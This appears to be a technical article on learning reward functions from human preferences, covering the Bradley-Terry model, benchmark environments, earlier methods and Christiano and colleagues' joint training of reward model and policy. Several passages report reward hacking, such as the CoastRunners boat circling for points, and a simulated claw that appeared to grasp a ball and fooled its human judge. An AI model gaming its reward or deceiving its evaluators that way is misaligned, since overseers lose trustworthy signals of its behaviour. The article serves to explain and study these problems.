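# Learning reward functions from human preferences in continuous control and image-based environments

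## Rewards, preferences and the test environments

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the function that computes the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A model learns a reward function from these choices, and the agent trains on the learned reward. Researchers first tried this on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended it to simulated robots with many joints and to Atari video games.

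### Observations, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a list of joint angles or a camera image, and responds with an action, such as a set of motor torques or a push of a joystick. The agent's policy, here usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. A sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. In the conventional set-up, the environment also returns a numerical reward at every step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these rewards. Later rewards normally count for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

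The algorithm has nothing else to go on. If the programmer forgot to mention something, the agent has no reason to care about it.

### Why a reward is hard to program

Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot learning to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures cleanliness. The reward also affects how well learning progresses, as well as what the agent ends up doing, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. A reward of 1 for a clean table and 0 for anything else would be correct, but nearly useless to a robot that starts with random movements and never receives the 1. Designers therefore reward partial progress, but the agent may then find a way to keep collecting partial rewards without finishing the task.

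The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) found that doing nothing could also score best. When they ran early learning agents on 55 Atari games, the best performer on Tennis and a few others was a baseline that did not play, since it never lost a point.

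In practice, people adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. Those behind eight publications described their process, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Rewards can be hard to design for simpler tasks too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a study with 11 practitioners, used a test domain called Hungry-Thirsty, in which earlier work had shown practitioners struggling to design rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that AI systems exploit rewards in more sophisticated ways as they grow more capable.

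### Why comparing is easier

A person could instead demonstrate the task, and inverse reinforcement learning would then infer a reward from the demonstration. This requires someone who can do the task, and nobody can steer a four-legged robot by setting eight torques many times a second. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) state in *DeepMind Control Suite* that humans cannot solve control problems of this type, so they had to check their tasks with learning agents.

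Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare behaviours consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially on the robot tasks. Someone scoring a wobbling step might be unsure whether it deserves a 4 or a 6, and might give it a different number an hour later. In the experiments, judges saw two clips of behaviour side by side, each one to two seconds long. Papers usually call these clips trajectory segments. The judge picked one, declared a tie, or declined to compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. An average comparison took three to five seconds.

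People can compare more than clips. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) distinguishes comparisons of single actions, of states and of trajectories. Comparing actions is hard if the judge must foresee where each one leads. A judge comparing trajectories only has to look at what happened, but the verdict covers the whole stretch and doesn't show which moment was responsible for it. Judges can also be fooled. In a case MIRI recounts, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball and the human observer thought it had grasped the ball.

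### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model is a function $\hat r$ that gives each observation and action a number. To learn it from comparisons, one needs a link between those numbers and the judge's choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Add up the predicted rewards over clip 1 and over clip 2, and call the sums $R_1$ and $R_2$. The probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is then

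$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training consists of changing $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

$$-\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)$$

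where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the judge chose clip 1, the reverse if the judge chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons.

If the model's rewards add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the judge prefers the first. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the judge picks the first clip and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the judge picks the second. A tie gives a loss of 0.95. The lowest possible loss for a tie is 0.69, which occurs when both sums are equal. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of 0.18 when the judge picks the first clip and 0.82 when the judge picks the second, so the less expected choice produces a correction to the two sums about four and a half times as large.

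Each preference reflects the total reward of a clip, so a judgment on a 25-step clip doesn't show which steps were responsible for it. The reward model can learn this only because similar steps appear in many clips, some preferred and some rejected.

### What the comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $25c$ to both sums when the clips are 25 steps long, so the predicted probability doesn't change. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore don't show where zero lies. This is harmless if all episodes (complete runs, from start to reset) last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. But if the agent's behaviour can end an episode early, the constant can change which behaviour earns the most reward. The agent may do best by merely surviving if all rewards are above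 zero, or by ending the episode as fast as possible if they are all below zero.

The scale of the learned reward reflects how consistent the judge is. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the difference in the example from 1.5 to 15, and the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.9999997. A judge who picks the first clip 82 percent of the time therefore produces a difference of 1.5, whatever the size of the reward anyone had in mind. If the judge never errs, the data don't determine a definite scale, because the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow.

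Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal more about the reward than perfect comparisons do. Perfect comparisons give only an order. They can show that A beats B and B beats C, but not whether B beats a coin toss between A and C, and an agent has to make choices like this in any environment that involves chance. Noisy comparisons also show how often A beats B, which can be used to calculate the difference between their rewards.

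Their strongest theorem is that such noisy comparisons determine the reward completely, except on transitions that can never occur. It requires comparisons between stretches of any length, including a single step against nothing at all, which would fix the zero point, and it requires the judge's errors to have exactly the assumed form. A few hundred human judgements on pairs of 1.5-second clips meet neither condition. Christiano and colleagues instead shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robots and 0.05 on Atari.

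### The test environments

Researchers mostly test these methods on tasks that already have a programmed reward. They hide it from the agent, train on comparisons alone, and then use it to measure how well the agent did. This reward is called the true reward, though "true" only means that the benchmark uses it to score agents. The score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners would count as a true reward in this sense, even though an agent can score highly without finishing the race.

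The first group of tasks uses robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies that touch the ground and each other. The robots include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and a humanoid. These are continuous control tasks, meaning that the actions are real numbers. Gymnasium's *Ant* documents a widely used version of one such task, in which the agent controls a four-legged robot by applying a torque between −1 and 1 to each of its eight hinges. The agent receives a state vector, a list of 105 physical quantities: 13 for position and posture, 14 velocities and 78 contact forces. (The previous version left the forces out by default, so two papers on "Ant" may have used different tasks.) The true reward at each step is 1 for staying healthy, which mostly means keeping the torso between 0.2 and 1 metre high, plus the forward speed, minus penalties for large torques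 and hard contacts.

Christiano and colleagues altered these tasks before using them. They removed the torque penalty, since a person watching a video cannot see torques. They also stopped episodes from ending when the robot fell, because the agent could infer the task from such endings even without seeing the reward. In their place they added a penalty, which the agent had to learn about along with the rest of the reward.

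The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same physics engine with more uniform conventions. Tassa and colleagues specify actions between −1 and 1, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and episodes of 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is about 1,000 on every benchmark task. The pendulum has 1 action dimension and 3 observation dimensions, the walker 6 and 24, the humanoid 21 and 67, and a second, more detailed humanoid 56 and 137. Rewards vary with the task. The running cheetah's reward is its forward speed divided by ten, capped at 1. The walker's reward combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum height and, when the task is to walk or run, forward speed. The suite is still a standard benchmark, and *V-Simba* (2026) tests its agents on 18 of the tasks.

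A researcher can also replace the state vector with a camera image. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) did this with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each. The body and the true reward stay the same.

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 object-handling tasks for one simulated robot arm on a table, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and putting a peg in a hole. Each action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the grip. The observation is 39 numbers: 18 for the hand, the gripper and up to two objects, the same 18 measurements from the step before, and the three coordinates of the goal. The true reward runs from 0 to 10 and gives separate credit for reaching, grasping and placing. *Meta-World+* (2025) records two different true rewards for each task, so it is worth checking which one a paper means.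 The environment also reports success or failure, and many experiments give the success rate instead of the reward. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) trains on the success signal alone, on the grounds that the detailed reward depends on the exact state of the world, which would be hard to obtain on a real robot.

For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues wrapped an emulator of the 1977 console so that an agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The true reward is the change in the game's score. Scores vary greatly in size between games, so many agents keep only the sign of each change, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains. Christiano and colleagues shrank the screen to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the agent the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show which way a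 ball is moving. They also painted over the score display so that the reward model couldn't learn to predict reward from the score alone.

### Human labels and scripted labels

A human label is a comparison made by a person. In the 2017 experiments, most human labels came from contractors, who were given a short description of the task and told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. A program can also compare clips by adding up the true reward over each one and picking the one with the larger total, which produces a scripted label. Papers call such a program a synthetic oracle or a scripted teacher.

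Scripted labels are popular because they are instant and require no human labor. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that human judging is too slow for testing many algorithms and that perfect judges are unrealistic. They instead use a set of imperfect scripts. One flips the correct answer 10 percent of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of the clip, as a forgetful viewer might. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or call near-equal clips a tie. The last draws its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true reward in place of the learned one and a constant $\beta$ in front of each sum. At $\beta = 0$ it picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the perfect judge. This script deserves some suspicion because its errors have exactly the form the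 reward model assumes, and human errors may not. Results from scripted labels are therefore only indirect evidence about people.

### Bodies and pixels

These benchmarks differ from the small early problems in two ways, the first of which is the body being controlled. A problem with a few discrete states fits in a table, and a designer can inspect every entry. In the benchmarks, joint torques are continuous. Even if each joint allowed only full torque in one direction, full torque in the other or none, the pendulum would have 3 possible actions, the ant 6,561 and the humanoid about ten billion.

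The agent's input also changes. Whoever supplies a state vector has already decided that joint angles matter and the colour of the floor doesn't. Early preference methods went further and relied on hand-designed features, chosen in advance as relevant to the reward. With pixels, nobody has made that selection, so the reward model has to identify the ball, the paddle or the tilt of a torso from the image.

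A task can involve continuous control without image observations, or image observations without continuous control. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent has to coordinate a simulated robot's joints, but it receives the robot's state directly as a vector. In Atari games, the agent has to interpret images, but it chooses from at most 18 discrete actions. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested both kinds of task, but it did not test control of a many-jointed robot from camera images alone.

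## Why methods for small tasks did not carry over

Researchers had been developing methods for learning from comparisons for several years before 2017. These methods worked well on the problems they were tested on, often with fewer than 50 comparisons, but they depended on those problems being small. In most of them, the agent received between two and eight numbers at each step.

### Inferring the judge's target policy

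Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, didn't learn a reward at all. They assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever of two short runs looks more like what that policy would have done. Both runs start from the same state, so the judge compares two ways of handling one situation. The policy has the form

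$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\phi(s)\cdot\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\phi(s)\cdot\theta_b}}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of hand-designed features of the state $s$ and $\theta_a$ holds one weight per feature for the action $a$. Such a policy is called log-linear, because the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is a weighted sum of the features. In mountain car, where a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth until it escapes a valley, the eight features are position, velocity, and powers and products of the two. There are two actions, so learning the policy means finding 16 numbers.

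To test a candidate $\theta$ against the judge's answers, the program simulates that policy from the starting state of each clip and measures how far the clip departs from the simulated runs. At every step it adds the distance between the two states and the distance between the two actions. If the expected totals for the two clips are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is

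$$P(1 \succ 2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$, set to 1 in the experiments, describes the judge's noise. With $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 3$ the probability is 0.84. The formula does the same job as the Bradley-Terry model with a slightly different curve, but it compares distances from a policy instead of sums of rewards.

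Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with a prior that favours small weights to give a posterior distribution over policies. This distribution has no closed form, so Wilson and colleagues sampled from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo. The algorithm treats a weight vector as a ball on a landscape where low ground means high probability. It gives the ball a random push, lets it roll for a while and records where it ends up. To estimate the slope of the landscape, the algorithm has to simulate new runs from the starting states of all the recorded pairs. The agent adopts the most probable policy among the samples.

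The samples also help choose which questions to ask. One rule draws two policies from the posterior and looks for a starting state where they behave differently. A slower rule estimates how much the answer to each possible question would change the posterior.

The method learned the target policy on all four benchmark tasks. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the slower rule did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions carefully also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. It made little difference on the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, where 25 random questions were enough. It also made little difference on the bicycle. Most positions of a bicycle lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so two runs from such a position look much the same. Wilson and colleagues therefore drew starting positions only from near balance, a restriction the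 designer has to know in advance.

A script judged all of these runs in place of a person, using a near-optimal policy that the researchers had designed by hand and the same distance formula that the learner assumed. The experiments show that the inference works when the learner's model of the judge is exactly right.

### Ranked actions and linear scores

In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a program that learns which actions are better in a given state. It sets a simulator to that state, tries each action, follows the current policy from there and compares the outcomes. It uses these comparisons to train one classifier for each pair of actions, and the classifiers' votes rank the actions. The top-ranked action in each state becomes the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

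Comparing outcomes avoids having to put them all on one numerical scale. In a simulation of chemotherapy, earlier researchers had assigned a reward of −60 to the death of a patient. Fürnkranz and colleagues only specified that survival beats death and that, among survivors, one treatment beats another if it is no worse on either tumour size or toxicity. If each treatment did better on one of the two, the program recorded no preference. The learned policy had a lower death rate than random doses or any of four fixed doses. However, four doses make six pairs of actions, and the program compared each pair ten times, so each state required 60 comparisons, which is practical for a script but not for a person.

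Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, learned a numerical score instead. They had in mind swarms of simple robots, where nobody knows what the individual robot should do but an observer can tell when the swarm is doing better. To avoid hand-designed features, their program logs the robot's sensor and motor values and sorts them into discrete states. A reading becomes a new state if it differs from every stored state by more than 0.45 in at least one value. The program describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spends in each state, and the score is a weighted sum of these fractions. An evolutionary search then changes the policy's weights at random and keeps the version with the highest sum of learned score and novelty bonus. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the judge 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when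 the search used the judge's preferences directly.

A sequel, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), replaced the novelty bonus with an estimate of how useful it would be to show the judge a given policy. On mountain car and a version of the cancer simulation, it needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) then allowed for judges of limited competence.

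*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) came closest to the methods that followed. Its agent needs no model of the environment and can choose continuous actions. The agent learns a linear reward from the comparisons and improves its policy using its own runs, limiting how far each update can move the policy. In most tasks the reward's features are radial basis functions, each measuring how close the current state is to one stored example. On the acrobot, with one comparison in most rounds, the median score after 15 rounds was −211, compared with −385 for an earlier method.

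| Method | What the judge compares | What the program learns | How it finds the policy | A larger task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short runs from one state | Distribution over policies | Hybrid Monte Carlo | Bicycle: 4 state variables, 5 actions, 100 policy weights |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Outcomes of two actions in one state | Ranking of actions | Repeated simulation and retraining | Pendulum: 2 state variables, up to 17 actions |
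| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | A whole run with earlier ones | Linear score over discrete states | Evolutionary search | Maze: 8 sensors, 2 motors, 121 policy weights |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole run with the best so far | Linear score over discrete states | Selection by expected usefulness | Cancer treatment: 2 state variables, 397 policy weights |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | A whole run with the best so far | Linear reward | Reinforcement learning without a model | Pendulum swing-up: 700 reward features, continuous actions |

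### A linear reward for Pong

In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues list most of these methods as requiring features that describe each trajectory. A linear reward has the form $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so comparisons can only adjust the weights $w$. If no weighted sum of the features expresses what the judge wants, more comparisons won't help.

Suppose the reward in Pong is a weighted sum of the raw pixels, and the judge prefers the paddle to be level with the ball. When the ball is high, the reward must be larger for a high paddle than for a low one. The ball's pixels contribute the same amount in both cases, so the weights on the high paddle's pixels must add up to more than the weights on the low paddle's pixels. When the ball is low, they must add up to less, so no single set of weights can match the judge's preference in both cases.

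A linear reward on pixels can apply a cruder rule that gives a penalty when the ball appears behind the agent's paddle, which is close to the game's own score. But in many clips of a second or two, neither side scores a point, so the judge must compare them by positioning alone.

To make a linear reward work, a designer would have to write a program that

- finds the agent's paddle and computes its height;
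- finds the ball, a few bright pixels, without confusing it with the walls or the score, and copes with frames in which there is no ball;
- subtracts the ball's position in an earlier frame to get its direction and speed;
- calculates where the ball will reach the paddle's column, including bounces off the walls;
- takes the absolute difference between that height and the paddle's.

A negative weight on this last number gives a sensible reward. But the designer has already done most of the work of defining that reward, and the judge's comparisons only have to determine the sign and size of one or two weights. The program would also be of little use for a different game.

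State vectors suit linear rewards better than images do. The simulated ant's forward speed is already in its state vector, so a linear reward can make it run. But a linear reward can't express the bonus for keeping the torso within a range of heights, because a linear function of height always favours either going higher or going lower.

### Why automatic features also failed to scale

Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method found its discrete states automatically, but they named the exponential growth in the number of states as its main limitation. Dividing each of the ant's eight joint angles and eight joint velocities into just three ranges gives about 43 million combinations, and an episode of 1,000 steps can visit at most 1,000 of them. The learned score gives no weight to states the robot hasn't visited before, so it would provide almost no information about a new run.

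The novelty bonus fails too. If one run visits $a$ states that the other doesn't, the other visits $b$ that the first doesn't, and they share $c$, the difference between them is

$$\frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This score is −1 if both runs visit the same states, and 2 if they visit the same number of states but have none in common. With 43 million states, nearly every pair of runs would score about 2, and the ant could earn the bonus by falling over in a slightly different way each time. The problem is worse with images, because one sufficiently changed value is enough to create a new state. A ball moving by its own width would create one even if nothing else on the screen changed.

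The distance that Wilson and colleagues used would also be misleading for images. If two frames differ only in the position of a small ball, the pixel distance between them is the same whether the ball has moved 5 pixels or 50.

### Resets, whole runs and small policies

In their methods, Wilson and Fürnkranz start runs from any state they choose. A physical robot can't be put back into the middle of a fall, but simulators usually allow this, so on the benchmarks the harder problem is choosing the states. A random position and speed is enough for mountain car, but a random state vector for the ant would usually describe an impossible body, and a random image isn't a Pong screen. Christiano and colleagues instead cut clips from the agent's ordinary experience, so two clips generally begin in different states. This makes the judge's answer harder to interpret, since one clip may look better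 only because it began in a better position.

Comparing whole runs from a fixed start also avoids arbitrary resets, but each judgment then has to cover up to 2,000 steps in the maze. Akrour and colleagues pointed out in both 2011 and 2012 that the judge may be reacting to only part of the run. Early in training, the judge may also see no reason to prefer one run over another. So few random acrobot runs reached the goal that Wirth and colleagues had to ensure every trial yielded a preference within its first three rounds. With short clips, a judge can still notice that one of two failing robots briefly moved its legs the right way.

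Policy size was another obstacle. The fixed-size policies in these experiments had between 12 and 397 weights, while a modest neural network for the ant, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 11,464. Evolutionary search changes weights at random, so it needs many more trials when there are this many. Hybrid Monte Carlo uses slopes, which helps, but estimating them takes many simulated steps. With 500 recorded comparisons, ten simulated runs for each and ten steps per run, a single slope would take 50,000 steps, and one sample requires many slopes. Wirth and colleagues used a Gaussian process policy, which has no fixed number of weights but took up most of the computing time even on their small tasks.

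The action-ranking method uses a separate classifier for each pair of actions. Even with only three torque settings per joint, the ant has about 21.5 million such pairs. Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves advised against this way of ranking when there are very many actions.

### The price of a flexible reward

A neural reward model removes the need to fix $\phi$ in advance. Its last layer is usually still a weighted sum, but the earlier layers compute the features, and training on the comparisons adjusts those layers along with the final weights. Such a network can learn to give higher reward when the paddle is near the ball, even if nobody has defined a feature for the paddle by hand.

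Learning a reward function from images requires far more information from the judge than learning one from a few features. Each choice between two clips provides at most one bit. A linear reward with three features has only two unknowns once its overall scale is set aside. If every question is chosen so well that a reliable answer halves the remaining possibilities, 20 answers reduce them to about a millionth. The four shrunken frames that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari contain 28,224 input values, so a single unit connected to all of them has 28,224 weights. Convolutional networks need fewer weights because they reuse them across the image, but they still have to learn which patterns matter.

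Linear rewards are also easier to fit. Wirth and colleagues used linear programming, which found the weights in under a tenth of a second and guaranteed that no others satisfied the objective better. Training a neural network offers no such guarantee. The earlier methods typically needed 15 to 50 well-chosen comparisons per task, while Christiano and colleagues collected hundreds for their simulated robots and thousands for Atari games.

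## Training a neural reward model alongside the policy

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together, with a judge comparing clips of the agent's behaviour throughout. A reward model can only learn about behaviour that appears in its clips, and an untrained agent shows very little. A simulated hopper with random weights falls over, and choosing the better of two falls gives almost no information about how to run. The agent has to improve before its clips can show running, and it needs a reward to improve.

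### Three processes at once

Their system runs three processes at the same time:

- The agent acts and records its observations and actions. The current reward model gives each step a number, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the sum of these numbers.
- A query process cuts clips from the recordings, picks pairs (usually ones on which several reward models disagree) and shows them to the judge. It stores each pair with the judge's answer.
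- A training process fits the reward model to the stored comparisons and passes the new weights to the agent.

The agent receives only the reward model's outputs, not the comparisons themselves. It also doesn't wait for the human judge, who needs several seconds per answer. On the Atari games, the reward model typically trained on one comparison for every ten steps the agent took. Over a run of 50 million steps with 5,500 comparisons, it used each comparison about 900 times on average.

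The policy and reward model don't have to train in parallel. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) alternated between them in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent trained for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model, then the reward model trained on all comparisons so far, and the cycle repeated 500 times. Human judges supplied new answers only about every 12 cycles, or every six hours.

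The reward model needs some comparisons before joint training can start. Christiano and colleagues used a policy with random weights to collect a quarter of all comparisons for the robot tasks and 500 for each Atari game. For Atari, they also trained the reward model on these comparisons for 200 passes before the agent began learning, because the agent might otherwise have learned a bad policy from a meaningless reward and never recovered.

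After that, they asked for fewer and fewer comparisons as training went on. On the robots, the rate after $T$ time steps was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it had halved after 2 million steps and fallen to a fifth after 8 million. A good reward is most urgent at the start, when the agent would otherwise learn the wrong thing. But some comparisons have to be left for later, because the agent will reach situations that no early clip contains. When Christiano and colleagues spent all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. With human judges the schedule was only approximate, since the contractors worked at irregular hours.

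Later comparisons also have less influence on the reward model when it trains on many earlier ones. On Atari, the training process therefore kept only the latest 3,000. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it had dropped the oldest 2,500, including all those from the untrained policy.

### More weights than comparisons

For the robots, the reward model is a small network that takes the state vector and the action as input, passes them through two layers of 64 units each, and outputs one number. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is negative, the unit multiplies it by 0.01, which lets the network represent nonlinear functions.

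The half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, has 17 observation numbers and 6 torques in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, so the network has 23 inputs. The number of adjustable parameters is

$$(23 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 5{,}761$$

The judge supplies 700 comparisons, or about one for every eight parameters in the reward model. Many parameter settings will reproduce all 700 answers, but they can give very different rewards for a posture that no clip contains.

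A smaller model would have been enough for this robot. Christiano and colleagues point out that the programmed rewards of all the robot tasks are quadratic functions of the inputs. A quadratic function of 23 inputs has only 299 coefficients besides the constant. They used the network anyway because they also wanted to teach behaviours with no such simple reward, such as a backflip. However, a network this flexible can also memorise the judge's answers without learning what distinguishes good clips from bad ones.

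### Limiting memorisation

The standard remedy for overfitting is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights, times a coefficient, to the loss. This discourages the large weights that let a network change its output sharply between similar inputs, as it must to memorise individual clips. The right coefficient is hard to know in advance and changes as comparisons come in.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty coefficient automatically. They held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37 percent. If the loss on these is much higher than the loss on the training comparisons, the network is memorising. If the two are nearly equal, the penalty may be preventing the network from learning as much as it could. The program kept the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. With a training loss of 0.30, for example, it would strengthen the penalty if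 the held-out loss rose above 0.45 and weaken it if the held-out loss fell below 0.33. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the coefficient changes by 0.1 percent per training step, so it takes about 700 steps to double.

Holding out 37 percent of the data is a lot when there are only 700 comparisons, because it leaves about 442 for training. An ensemble reduces the loss because each member can train on comparisons that another member holds out. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. For a large collection, such a sample also misses a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons. These missing comparisons presumably served as the held-out set, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

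The agent's reward is the average of the three networks' outputs. The networks should roughly agree where the comparisons determine the reward well. Elsewhere, averaging partly cancels their errors, unless all three make the same one. Before averaging, the program shifts and rescales each network's output to the same mean and spread. Otherwise, a network whose rewards ranged from −10 to 10 would influence the average far more than one whose rewards ranged from −1 to 1, even if both ranked every clip identically.

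It isn't clear how much the ensemble contributes. Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single network because choosing questions by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random and slowed the reward model's updates. But they don't report whether averaging the networks' predictions would by itself have improved the reward.

### Why the scale matters

If the program didn't normalise the learned reward, its scale would drift during training. As the reward model fits the judge's answers better, the differences between its summed rewards tend to grow, so the learning algorithm would receive larger and larger rewards for the same behaviour.

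On Atari, Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation to 0.05 so that they could keep the settings that work with real game scores. The value is small because most steps in an Atari game give no reward. If a game gives one point every 400 steps, its rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Ibarz and colleagues used the same value, which they had found by experiment, and described deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to reward scale.

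Mistakes in this kind of training are hard to notice. Matthew Rahtz reimplemented the system as a side project, and his *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes how training failed for a couple of months because of errors in normalising the rewards and the pixel data. The reward model predicted the comparisons well throughout. Accuracy on comparisons only measures whether the better clip has the larger total predicted reward, which stays the same if every reward is multiplied by a thousand. After Rahtz fixed these errors, settings that had worked on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, still succeeded in only one of three repeat runs.

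### Allowing for random answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge almost never makes a mistake when one clip is much better than the other. Real judges press the wrong key now and then however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so if $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability for a clip, the corrected probability is

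$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

The predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows the case where the judge picks the clip with the smaller sum of predicted rewards. The slope measures how strongly the comparison pushes the two sums towards the judge's answer.

| Lead of the rejected clip | Loss without correction | Loss with correction | Slope without correction | Slope with correction |
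|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Without the correction for labeling errors, the loss on a wrong answer grows without limit as the gap in predicted reward between the two segments grows, so one mistake on an obvious pair can outweigh dozens of correct answers. The correction keeps the predicted probability of either answer at or above 0.05, which caps the loss at −log 0.05, or about 3.0. When the gap is large, the comparison then has almost no effect on the reward model.

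The correction also allows large differences in reward. Suppose a judge picks the wrong clip 5 percent of the time even when one robot sprints and the other lies on its back. The plain formula fits this error rate best with a reward difference of only 2.9, where it predicts that the judge will pick the better clip 95 percent of the time. The corrected formula approaches 95 percent only as the difference becomes very large, so the reward model can still learn a large difference between the two clips despite the judge's occasional mistakes.

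The formula has the drawback of treating a judge's mistake and the reward model's mistake alike. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, even a correct answer from the judge has little effect on it. The L2 penalty helps a little by discouraging very large differences.

Ten percent was a reasonable guess, if slightly low. It implies that 5 percent of answers are wrong, and Ibarz and colleagues found error rates between 5 and 10 percent among their human judges.

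### Learning from a reward that changes

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward function, but here it changes every time the reward model updates. The policy influences these changes because it produces the clips that the judge compares. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a feedback loop between the policy and its evaluator. Refitting keeps the reward model up to date with the agent's current behavior, but it also changes the objective while the agent is still learning.

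Training the two together is difficult because the agent's predictions of future reward lag behind changes to the reward model. Suppose an early reward model gives a walking robot 0.2 per step for leaning forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent learns to expect a total of 20 from holding that posture. If new comparisons then reduce this reward to zero, the agent still predicts 20 at first, and its predictions stay wrong until it has collected enough new experience to correct them.

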